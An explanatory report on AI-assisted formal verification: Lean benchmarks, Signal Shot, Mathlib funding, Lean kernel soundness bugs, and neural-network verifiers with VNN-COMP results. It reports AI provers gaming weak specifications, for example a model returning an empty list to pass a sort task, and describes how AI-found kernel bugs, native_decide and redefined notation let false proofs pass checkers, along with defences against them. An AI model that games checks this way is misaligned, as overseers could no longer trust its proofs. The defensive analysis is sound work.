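One Lean task in the benchmark asks for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, so 5, 3, 5, 2 becomes 2, 3, 5. Its formal specification has two clauses, here with l for the input and r for the output:

- r is in ascending order.
- For every x, x is in r exactly when x is in l and occurs once in r.

Lean accepted a model's proof for a function that returns the empty list for every input, even though the specification looks right at a glance. If r is empty, no x is in r and no x occurs once in r, so both halves of the second clause are false for every x, and the clause holds. The trick is the same as with the textbook's sorting function, but here a model actually used it.

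The output 3 on its own would pass too, as would any ordered selection from l without repeats. The specification rules out extra items and repeated items but not missing ones. Its author probably meant to replace the second clause with two:

- For every x, x is in r exactly when x is in l.
- No x occurs more than once in r.

Returning an empty list now fails on any non-empty input. Once the specification is right, the rest can run without a person. The model writes a sorting function and a proof, the script looks for cheating, Lean checks the proof, and the model uses any error messages to try again. But somebody has to notice that the first specification was wrong. The task file included a sample input with the correct answer, which would have exposed the fault, but Lean ignored it because it was written as a comment.

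Errors of this kind also raise scores. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful answers for each combination of language and source, about 125 in total. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% came from poor translations. If the sample is representative, about a quarter of the successful answers solved a different task from the intended one.

Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they make up a larger share of a model's successes than of the benchmark as a whole. Suppose 5% of the specifications in a test are too weak, and a model solves all of these but only half of the sound ones. It will solve 52.5% of the tasks, and 9.5% of its successes will be on weak specifications. The inspectors found many faults in Verus, mostly from bad translations, and far fewer in Dafny.

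### What newer models can do

The best models in the test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old, so current ones would presumably score higher. The paper also reports progress on an easier task, in which the model receives finished Dafny code and only has to complete the proof. Claude 3 Opus scored 68% in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 89%, so the failure rate fell by about two-thirds in little more than a year. The team's headline figure of 96% is for several models combined, so it isn't comparable with the 68%.

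Most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines, so they don't tell us much about large programs. Theodore Ehrenborg, who co-wrote the benchmark, gave a talk on verification benchmarks in March 2026. Lummis (2026) announced the talk in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, cautioning that the most impressive AI proofs had been in mathematics and that the techniques behind them don't carry over directly to software.

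One longer project reported by the Lean FRO (2026) produced a Lean proof about the borrow checker of the Move programming language, the component that rejects unsafe uses of memory. The work took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. That is roughly a four- to fivefold speed-up, well short of the 17 to 117 times that ARIA's small teams would need to verify a system the size of seL4 in one sprint. Nobody did the work without AI, so the speed-up depends on how accurate the estimate is.

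### Signal Shot

BAIF's largest project, Signal Shot, applies the same methods to the messaging service Signal, which de Moura says protects the messages of over 100 million people. The foundation, the Lean FRO and Signal announced the project on 20 April 2026. It aims to verify both Signal's protocol and its Rust code in Lean.

*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), presented at the launch, sets out the project's stages. Some contributors prove that the protocols resist a modelled attacker, while others prove that individual Rust functions compute what they should. The project then has to connect the two sets of proofs, because neither alone shows that the code implements a secure protocol. Later work covers how Signal manages a conversation over time and how its protocols behave in combination. The launch slides give no budget or completion date.

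One function from the slides shows how large the pieces are. Signal's cryptography works with numbers too big for a single machine word, so the code stores each one as five 64-bit numbers. The function makes such a number smaller. Its specification requires the output to have the same remainder as the input when divided by a fixed number p, and limits the size of each of the output's five parts and of the whole number. Both requirements are needed, because a function that returned its input unchanged would preserve the remainder, and one that always returned zero would stay within the limits.

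In Tegmark's division of labour, humans write the specifications and coding agents can write the proofs. Humans also review the finished proofs, because a proof that Lean accepts may still be slow to check or hard to maintain.

Real cryptographic specifications sometimes contain errors. Symbolic Software (2026) claims to have found a wrong rounding constant in the specification of libcrux, a verified cryptography library. Symbolic Software is in a bitter dispute with the library's makers, so its account is not neutral, but anyone can check the constant against the published standard.

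Signal Shot also depends on Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean. Lean checks theorems about the translation, so Aeneas is part of the trusted computing base.

BAIF's main contribution is VeriLib, a website and set of open tools that show how much of a project is verified. Separate programs extract the list of functions from the Rust code, the Verus proofs and the Lean proofs, and VeriLib merges the results into one map. It also lists every place where an author told the checker to accept something unproved. This is modest but valuable, because a user can't tell from the word "verified" alone what she is still trusting. VeriLib has pages for a cryptography library, two storage systems and the Lean translation of zlib.

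The most visible users of these tools are the people working on Signal Shot. Tegmark names 16 outside collaborators from universities, companies and other institutions. Signal's engineers were already running formal proofs whenever they changed part of their code, but with tools from Cryspen, a verification company. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, these proofs catch changes that could crash the program, but cover only the core of one new component. Cryspen considers verification of the full codebase "still some distance away". The company says in *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) that it intends to contribute to Signal Shot.

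RAND, a nonprofit research organization, is paying for a comparable trial on older software. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the project, in which the companies Galois and Math, Inc. aim to show that AI can help verify the C code behind critical infrastructure at commercial scale. They hope to cut work that now takes person-years to person-days. Legacy C will probably be a harder test than Signal's code, which is written in modern Rust, a language that already rules out many memory errors.

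### Topos and its modelling tool

The Topos Institute works on models of the world, the part of guaranteed safe AI that critics find least plausible. Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists Jaan Tallinn, who also funds LawZero, and the quantum-computing company Quantinuum among the major donors. Topos has had grants from DARPA, the US National Science Foundation, ARIA and Atlas Computing, among others. This mix makes it less dependent on AI safety donors than Atlas was at its start.

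Topos Institute's main tool for this purpose is CatColab, which lets several people build a formal model together in a shared notebook. The institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) promised that users could start with loose notes and end with a detailed model, built by a large team, that a computer could simulate. A user first chooses a "logic", which sets the rules for one kind of model, such as a database schema, a biochemical network or a Petri net.

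Much of the recent work has gone into combining models. Version 0.6, described in Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), lets users join stock-flow diagrams, which track quantities that rise and fall, by declaring that two models share a stock. Suppose one team models an epidemic in which the number of infected people, I, grows through new infections and shrinks as people recover:

dI/dt = 0.3I − 0.1I

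Another team's hospital model moves 5% of infected people into wards each day, which removes 0.05I. If the two models share the stock I, their effects add up:

dI/dt = 0.3I − 0.1I − 0.05I = 0.15I

Infections now grow by about 15% a day instead of 20%, and neither team had to rewrite its model. If the first team had already counted hospital patients in its 0.1, though, the combined model would subtract them twice. The mathematics guarantees that the models fit together as written, but people still have to check that both teams mean the same thing by "infected".

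CatColab can also do a little verification. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) added a check of whether a Petri net can reach a given state from its starting state. In a model of drug deliveries, for example, a user could ask whether an uninspected batch can ever reach a pharmacy. Other new features simulate a system's behaviour, which helps users explore a model but doesn't prove anything about it.

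The Topos Institute has delivered a working tool, CatColab, and keeps improving it, with releases in January, March and June 2026. CatColab is still well short of the toolkit ARIA wants, which would also hold specifications, programs and certificates for AI agents to work on. Topos's own examples include models of an epidemic, the motion of a fluid and the effects of a cap-and-trade system. These demonstrations show the range of models CatColab can express, but it would be much stronger evidence of the tool's value if a hospital or regulator relied on it for a real decision.

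## Lean, Mathlib and the bodies that maintain them

Signal Shot, the zlib translation and many recent AI results in mathematics all depend on Lean to check their proofs. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. It is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so people can write a program and prove theorems about it in the same file.

### How the kernel checks a proof

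Many compilers check types. They reject a program that hands a word to a function expecting a number, for example. Lean extends the idea to logic through the Curry–Howard correspondence, which The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes as relating propositions to types and proofs to programs. To check a proof, the kernel checks that a program has the right type. Here is a theorem in three lines:

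```
theorem swap (p q : Prop)
    (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The letters p and q stand for any two propositions, ∧ means "and", and h is a proof of "p and q". The theorem is that "q and p" follows. The last line is the proof, and the kernel handles it roughly like this:

1. It confirms that the statement makes sense, since p and q are propositions and ∧ joins two propositions.
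2. It works out the type of each part. Since h proves "p and q", h.right proves q and h.left proves p.
3. It applies the rule for "and", which turns a proof of q followed by a proof of p into a proof of "q and p".
4. It compares this result with the statement. They match, so it accepts the theorem.

If the author had written h.left first, the result would have been "p and q", and Lean would have rejected it.

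In longer proofs the two types rarely match letter for letter. To accept that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the kernel has to calculate that both sides equal the same number. It also has rules for new types that users define. Several of the kernel's recent bugs were in the code for these calculations and rules.

People and AI models seldom write long proofs in this raw form. They use tactics, which are commands that search for the steps. Lean assembles the result into a complete proof for the kernel to check, so nobody has to trust the tactics.

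### Mathlib

Mathlib, begun in 2017, is Lean's main library of definitions and proved theorems. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory that helped build the platform for the proof, describes the proof as more than five times the size of Mathlib, which puts Mathlib at under 2.6 million lines.

Anyone can propose an addition to Mathlib. Volunteers, many of them academic mathematicians, review it, and a smaller group of maintainers decides whether to merge it. Lean's kernel has already checked the logic, so the reviewers ask whether a definition is the right one, whether a theorem is general enough for others to use, and whether the library already contains it. A poor definition takes a lot of work to fix once other people have built on it.

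AI provers learn from Mathlib's proofs and cite its theorems in their own. A model that needs the fact that there are infinitely many primes can cite the existing theorem instead of proving it again. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean and Mathlib when it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathlib also supplies statements that the AI's makers didn't write, so if a company claims that its model has proved a famous conjecture, outsiders can compare the theorem with a version that volunteers had agreed on beforehand.

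Proofs about software need different definitions, such as what a programming language's commands do or how long an algorithm takes. CSLib, announced in August 2025, is meant to be a Mathlib for computer science. Its leaders come from Stanford, Google DeepMind, Amazon, the University of Southern Denmark and the Lean FRO, among others. If it succeeds, teams that verify software will share definitions that many people have read, and fewer will have to write their own and risk getting them wrong.

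### Who pays for it

For several years, de Moura and a student, Sebastian Ullrich, were the only people adding code to Lean. In autumn 2021, Convergent Research asked them if they wanted to turn it into a focused research organization (FRO), according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). They founded the Lean FRO in July 2023. Its founding notice (Lean FRO, 2023) lists the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin as donors.

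The main gifts to Lean and Mathlib since 2021 are listed below. The Simons Foundation reports the first two amounts, and the Lean FRO reports the later gifts it received and the one to the Mathlib Initiative.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | Charles Hoskinson | Carnegie Mellon University, for a centre focused on Lean | $20m |
| 2023 | Simons Foundation International | Lean FRO | $5m |
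| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | $5m |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Mathlib Initiative | $5m |
| February 2026 | Harmonic, an AI company | Lean FRO | Not stated |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Lean FRO | Not stated; the largest single gift in its history |

The Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, opened officially in September 2025. The AI for Math Fund, which pays for research and tools that connect AI with mathematics, announced $18 million in grants the same month, and 14 of the funded projects involve Lean. The fund's money comes from XTX Markets, the trading firm that Gerko founded, which means much of the recent support for Lean and related projects traces back to him.

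Amazon's gift was presumably more than $5 million, since it set a record. Amazon also employs de Moura, the FRO's chief architect, as a senior principal applied scientist. The company has used Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access rules, and privacy software in one of its cloud products, so it has good reason to want a reliable kernel. Lean is open source and outsiders can write their own checkers, so a donor could hardly corrupt the proofs unnoticed.

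The greater danger is that the money stops. Two gifts of $5 million each, spread over five years and 20 engineers, come to $100,000 per engineer per year, which would barely cover salaries. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that "without this money, it would be impossible to run". The FRO's five years end in 2028, when it is due to disband and hand over to a foundation like those behind Linux and the Rust language. Those foundations can draw on many companies that depend on the software. Lean has begun to attract such companies, but it still relies heavily on philanthropy.

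The FRO publishes roadmaps, so readers can compare its plans with its results. In August 2025 the Lean FRO (2025) completed its second-year plan by releasing a new compiler and "grind", a tactic that automates many routine steps. The third-year plan promised a code formatter, which Rothgang (2025) welcomed in *Discussion*, but the formatter is still on the list for September 2026 to February 2027. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* lists a larger target, the ability to handle million-line proofs, which Lean has since exceeded by checking proofs of 13 and 17 million lines.

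### What the zlib proof covers

The FRO's translation of zlib is the best-known example of AI writing and proving ordinary software in Lean. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, ten AI agents built and proved it autonomously. That is a count of agents rather than human hours, so it can't be compared directly with the person-years spent on seL4. In simplified notation, one of the main theorems is

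decompress(compress(d, k)) = d

for every file d smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level k. In June 2026 the Lean FRO showed a later version in which the user chooses the size limit.

The round-trip theorem alone would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged and so compress nothing. Other proofs in the project, covering the compression format and its checksums, rule this out. But the round-trip theorem covers only data that the program's own compressor produced, so it does not apply to the data an attacker would send.

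Such malformed files exposed the missing size check and the memory overflow. Over about 19 hours, 16 testing programs ran the code more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the Lean code itself. But one 156-byte ZIP file listed its contents as several exabytes, and the archive reader used that figure without checking it and ran out of memory.

A similar file triggered the overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, calculating the sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and prepared to read an enormous file into them.

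The original zlib, written in C, has had worse problems. The release notes in *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* list several recently repaired memory errors, including one that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. The Lean version's advantage here comes partly from the theorems and partly from the language, which checks array access, so a rewrite in Rust would have brought some of the same benefit without any proof.

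### When the prover attacks the checker

Lean matters to AI safety because it could let people use the work of an AI they don't trust. Lean's kernel would then have to withstand an opponent, whereas for most of its history it only had to catch honest mistakes. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that AI provers learn partly by trial and error. If the reward depends on Lean accepting a proof, a model that happens to find a bug is rewarded for exploiting it. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

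A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. Anything can be proved from a single contradiction, so such a bug puts every theorem in doubt until someone confirms that its proof doesn't exploit the bug.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes de Moura's explanation at length.

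Lean's users can define new types out of old ones, such as trees made of lists of trees. The kernel converts these nested definitions into a simpler form. If the simpler form didn't use one of the type's parameters, the kernel dropped that parameter before checking it, so the parameter could contain a meaningless expression. Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had a different bug, which the same expression happened to exploit. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report of the kernel bug.

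This was one of five soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed within two months. Besides nanoda, the table includes lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, and comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof separately from the code that produced it.

| Release | Fault | Found by | Which safeguard would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A hostile program running alongside the kernel could slip in a bad definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
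| 28 July | Unchecked parameters in nested types | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | An up-to-date nanoda, but not comparator alone |
| 14 September | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda |
| 14 September | The kernel skipped a check on what counts as a proposition | Selsam, likewise | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
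| 14 September | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Selsam, likewise | Any checker that doesn't use the runtime |

The details come from Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*. Selsam's three bugs all need a deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten a mathematician who checks her own ordinary proofs, but they matter a great deal to someone who receives a proof from an AI system.

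Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. That is usually true, but nanoda shared one of the September bugs, and lean4lean shared the July bug because it had copied that part of the official design. If a false proof had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each of two checkers, and the checkers' faults were independent, one false proof in a million would pass both. But an attacker can search for a false proof that passes both, as the Collatz disproof showed, and the calculation doesn't apply in that case.

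Running a proof through more checkers still makes an attacker's job harder. In April 2026 the Lean FRO opened a public site that compares independent checkers, and it now plans a single command that runs a proof through every checker shipped with Lean. *Lean 4.34.0* makes the kernel re-examine some of the rules it generates and refuse to compute numbers larger than 128 megabytes. It also requires a newer version of the arithmetic library GMP, because bugs in older versions could lead Lean to unsound results.

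Another approach is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs about parts of the kernel, and the work exposed a soundness bug. A proof that a checker never accepts a falsehood has to assume something beyond Lean's logic, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency.

The FRO also wants AI companies with unreleased models to keep attacking the kernel. This is sensible because those companies can find bugs first, but it leaves the kernel partly dependent on the companies whose proofs it checks.

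Rocq and Isabelle are older proof assistants. Rocq, which CompCert uses, has a logic similar to Lean's and also handles new types inside its kernel. Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, has a simpler logic, and its main version builds new types out of more basic definitions. A mistake there normally produces an error rather than a false theorem, so Isabelle's design looks better suited to hostile proofs in this respect. Its creator, Lawrence Paulson, discusses the Collatz affair in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* and acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. Most AI mathematics nevertheless uses Lean, largely because of Mathlib and its community.

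### Extra axioms and misleading statements

A proof can also be misleading even if the kernel has no bugs. Lean proofs normally rely on three standard axioms, but a file can add others. One tactic, native_decide, runs a compiled program and accepts the result as an axiom, which makes the compiler part of the trusted computing base.

Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used this tactic. Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical version returned nothing and the compiled version returned the entire text. This mismatch made it possible to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and the theorem followed from that contradiction. A command that lists a theorem's axioms shows a fourth one for this proof, which warns anyone who runs it.

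A misleading statement is harder to spot. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line makes "+" mean multiplication for whole numbers. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true under that reading because 1 × 0 is 0. The list of axioms contains nothing suspicious, the official tools of the time did not flag the proof, and Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". Rute also mentions a subtler case involving the AI company DeepSeek, so the problem is not limited to contrived examples.

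Comparator is the main defence. It exports the AI's proof as plain data, rechecks it, and confirms that it proves the statement in the user's file using only permitted axioms. In Rute's example, the "+" in the user's file would mean addition, so the two statements would differ. If the user's statement is wrong, however, comparator will still check the proof against that wrong statement.

The formal proof may also differ from the paper that describes it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed a month later that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but Lean's acceptance of that code doesn't show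 that the paper's argument is correct.

### Checking the Riemann Hypothesis in a day

The largest test of these defences came in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof, with the backing of the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative.

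Much of the work went into ruling out the tricks described above. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that the statement matched the definition already in Mathlib. Nanoda and con-leche both accepted the complete proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), con-leche is one of two checkers that come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on exported data, so hostile code in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

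This is strong evidence, and far better than trusting Anthropic or Claude, but it wasn't quite complete at the time of the announcement. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November the official kernel was still rechecking the full exported proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

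The case suits Lean unusually well because mathematicians had long agreed on the statement. The same checkers would have no agreed statement of an AI agent's safety to compare a proof with.

### More proofs than people can review

Anthropic says Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, a rate of about one Mathlib's worth of lines every two days. Checking 17 million lines took about a day, but people will need much longer to decide what to keep. According to Anthropic, about 10.5 million of the proof's 13 million lines are not generated boilerplate, and the proof is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". A volunteer reviewing 1,000 lines per working day would need about 42 years to review those 10.5 million lines.

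The kernel has already checked most of those lines for correctness, but they still need human review before anyone can build on them. A library with ten slightly different definitions of the same object is harder for people to use, and probably for AI models as well. Reviewers can lower their standards to keep up, which would make Mathlib less useful to the AI provers that depend on it, or keep their standards and leave much of the new mathematics out of the library.

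The FRO is responding by building separate projects for it. Tau Ceti is a library in which mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every contribution against published criteria. Palomar is a registry that checks Lean proofs from elsewhere and records exactly what each one proves, which libraries it depends on, and reviewers' comments.

Tau Ceti could handle far more proofs than volunteers can, but its AI reviewers may miss the same bad definitions as its AI authors, and the kernel won't catch them. Tau Ceti builds on Mathlib, which doesn't depend on it, so its mistakes shouldn't spread into the library that everyone else uses.

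## University research on verifying neural networks and its annual competition

Nobody has an agreed formal statement of what makes an AI agent safe. University researchers who verify neural networks avoid this difficulty by asking a narrower question. For a trained network f, they choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, and try to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

For an image classifier, X might contain slightly altered copies of one photograph, and Y the outputs that give the right label. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input in X produces an output in Y. It can return a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y, but it often runs out of time before finding either.

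### Two neurons and four cases

Many of these networks consist of ReLU neurons. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a neuron is "on" when the sum fed into it is positive and "off" when it isn't. Here is a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 3. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU is at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1 and the second only if x₂ is −1, but the method ignores the fact that both neurons depend on x₂.

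Splitting the problem by which neurons are on gives an exact answer, because within each case the network is an ordinary linear formula.

| First neuron | Second neuron | y equals | Why y is at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ | x₁ ≤ 1, taken twice |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ ≤ 1 plus x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ ≤ 1 plus −x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 ≤ 2 |

So y is never more than 2, which proves the claim, and the input (1, 0) shows that it can reach 2.

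A third neuron could be on or off in each of these four cases, which would make eight. With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, and for 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, many combinations can't occur, and many neurons never switch. Small input sets are much easier to verify because they leave fewer cases to check. For example, if x₁ stays between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.25, both neurons above are always on and only one case remains.

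No known method avoids the explosion for every network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits Guy Katz and colleagues with showing in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester has built test problems by turning logical formulas into ReLU networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore quickly solve a famously hard problem in logic.

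### From SMT solvers to graphics chips

Reluplex, which Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, extended SMT solving to neural networks. It first looks for a solution to the linear constraints alone, then repairs the neurons whose values are wrong. It splits a neuron into on and off cases only if the repairs keep failing. The team tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on and off neurons is found to be impossible, the tool records it and skips every later case that contains it.

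Linear bound propagation takes a different route and replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1. Adding up the lines for the two neurons in the example gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, so this proves the original claim without considering separate cases. Huan Zhang and colleagues published a method of this kind, CROWN, in 2018. Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at ETH Zurich published the closely related DeepPoly a year later.

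Zonotopes also preserve the connection between neurons. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving limited distances along fixed directions. In the example, the pair (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) fills a diamond with half the area of the square that intervals allow. The corner where both values equal 2, which caused the error in the interval method, lies outside the diamond.

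If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can tighten them by splitting neurons into on and off cases, which researchers call branch and bound. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 2.5. The linear bound of 3 doesn't prove this, so the verifier splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, y is at most 2 and the branch is finished. If it is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on the second neuron as well, and y is at most 2 in both new cases. This takes three cases instead of four. On a large network, the method can avoid an enormous number of cases, and a graphics chip can work on many branches at once.

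α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier, combines all this. The α refers to the lines below each ReLU, whose slope can be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, slopes of 1 show only that y is at least −2, while slopes of 0 show that it is at least 0, which is exact. The tool searches for good slopes automatically. The β refers to its way of feeding "this neuron is on" into the bounds.

*Clip-and-Verify*, a talk by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a recent addition that removes inputs that can't be counterexamples. In the branch where the first neuron is on, the linear bound on y is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. That exceeds 2.5 only if x₁ is above 2/3 and x₂ is above 0, so the verifier can discard all other inputs. On the small region that remains, a new linear bound gives y ≤ 2.25, so the verifier no longer needs to split the second neuron.

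### How the competition works

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, invited teams in February to enter remotely, and the organizers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. In between, the competition went through these steps:

1. Researchers and companies proposed benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit.
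2. The entrants voted. A benchmark with support from at least half of them went into the regular track, and the rest went into an extended track.
3. Each team submitted its tool with scripts to install and run it automatically, and picked one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the one with 32 virtual processors and a 24-gigabyte graphics chip.
4. The organizers ran the tools. By the rules, the time limits within one benchmark may add up to at most six hours, for example 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each.
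5. Each correct answer earned 10 points, each wrong one cost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" counted as zero. The organizers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

Networks arrive in a common file format called ONNX, and specifications in a language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, not the property itself. For the two-neuron network it could look like this:

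```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 3.0))
```

If a verifier returns "unsat", no input meets all these conditions, so y is always below 3. If it returns "sat", it must also supply an input that meets them. The first version of the language had no formal grammar, so each team read the files slightly differently. It also had no way to express comparisons between two runs of the same network. Version 2.0, which came out in 2026, fixes both problems, and every benchmark in that year's regular track used it alongside the old version.

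The penalty discourages guessing, since a tool gains by guessing only if its chance of being right is above 150/160, or about 94%. But the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They penalize a false "unsat" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so mistakes on hard problems can easily go unpenalized.

### The results in 2025 and 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. The 2026 figures below come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Wrong answers include counterexamples that failed the organizers' check.

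| Tool | Group | Main method | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Wrong answers 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
| vibecheck | Stony Brook | Several, in AI-written code | – | 2,278.6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | Zonotopes | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason | SMT-style search | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
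| NNV | Vanderbilt | Star sets, a more flexible relative of zonotopes | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | Zonotopes | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1 |
| Bright | Kent | Linear bounds, branch and bound | – | 1,000.5 | 0 |
| n2v | Vanderbilt | Star sets and zonotopes | – | 984.5 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen | Linear bounds without branching | – | 665.3 | 14 |
| ACT | New South Wales | Branch and bound, testing | – | 650.3 | 10 |
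| nnenum | Stony Brook | Star sets | 740.3 | 489.3 | 58 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | Search for counterexamples | 593.3 | 450.8 | 2 |
| Agate | David Shriver, independent | Interval bounds | – | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), on the award page *Alpha-Beta-CROWN*, list the original team's universities as Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and UCLA, and the project is now led from Illinois by Huan Zhang. Its lead over the rest has probably grown. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, reports that the best verifiers used to complement each other, with each solving problems the others couldn't. In 2026 α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks.

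Neither Marabou nor a verifier from ETH Zurich appears in either year's ranking, but the Marabou team supplied one of the benchmarks, and Bright uses the ETH group's bounding technique.

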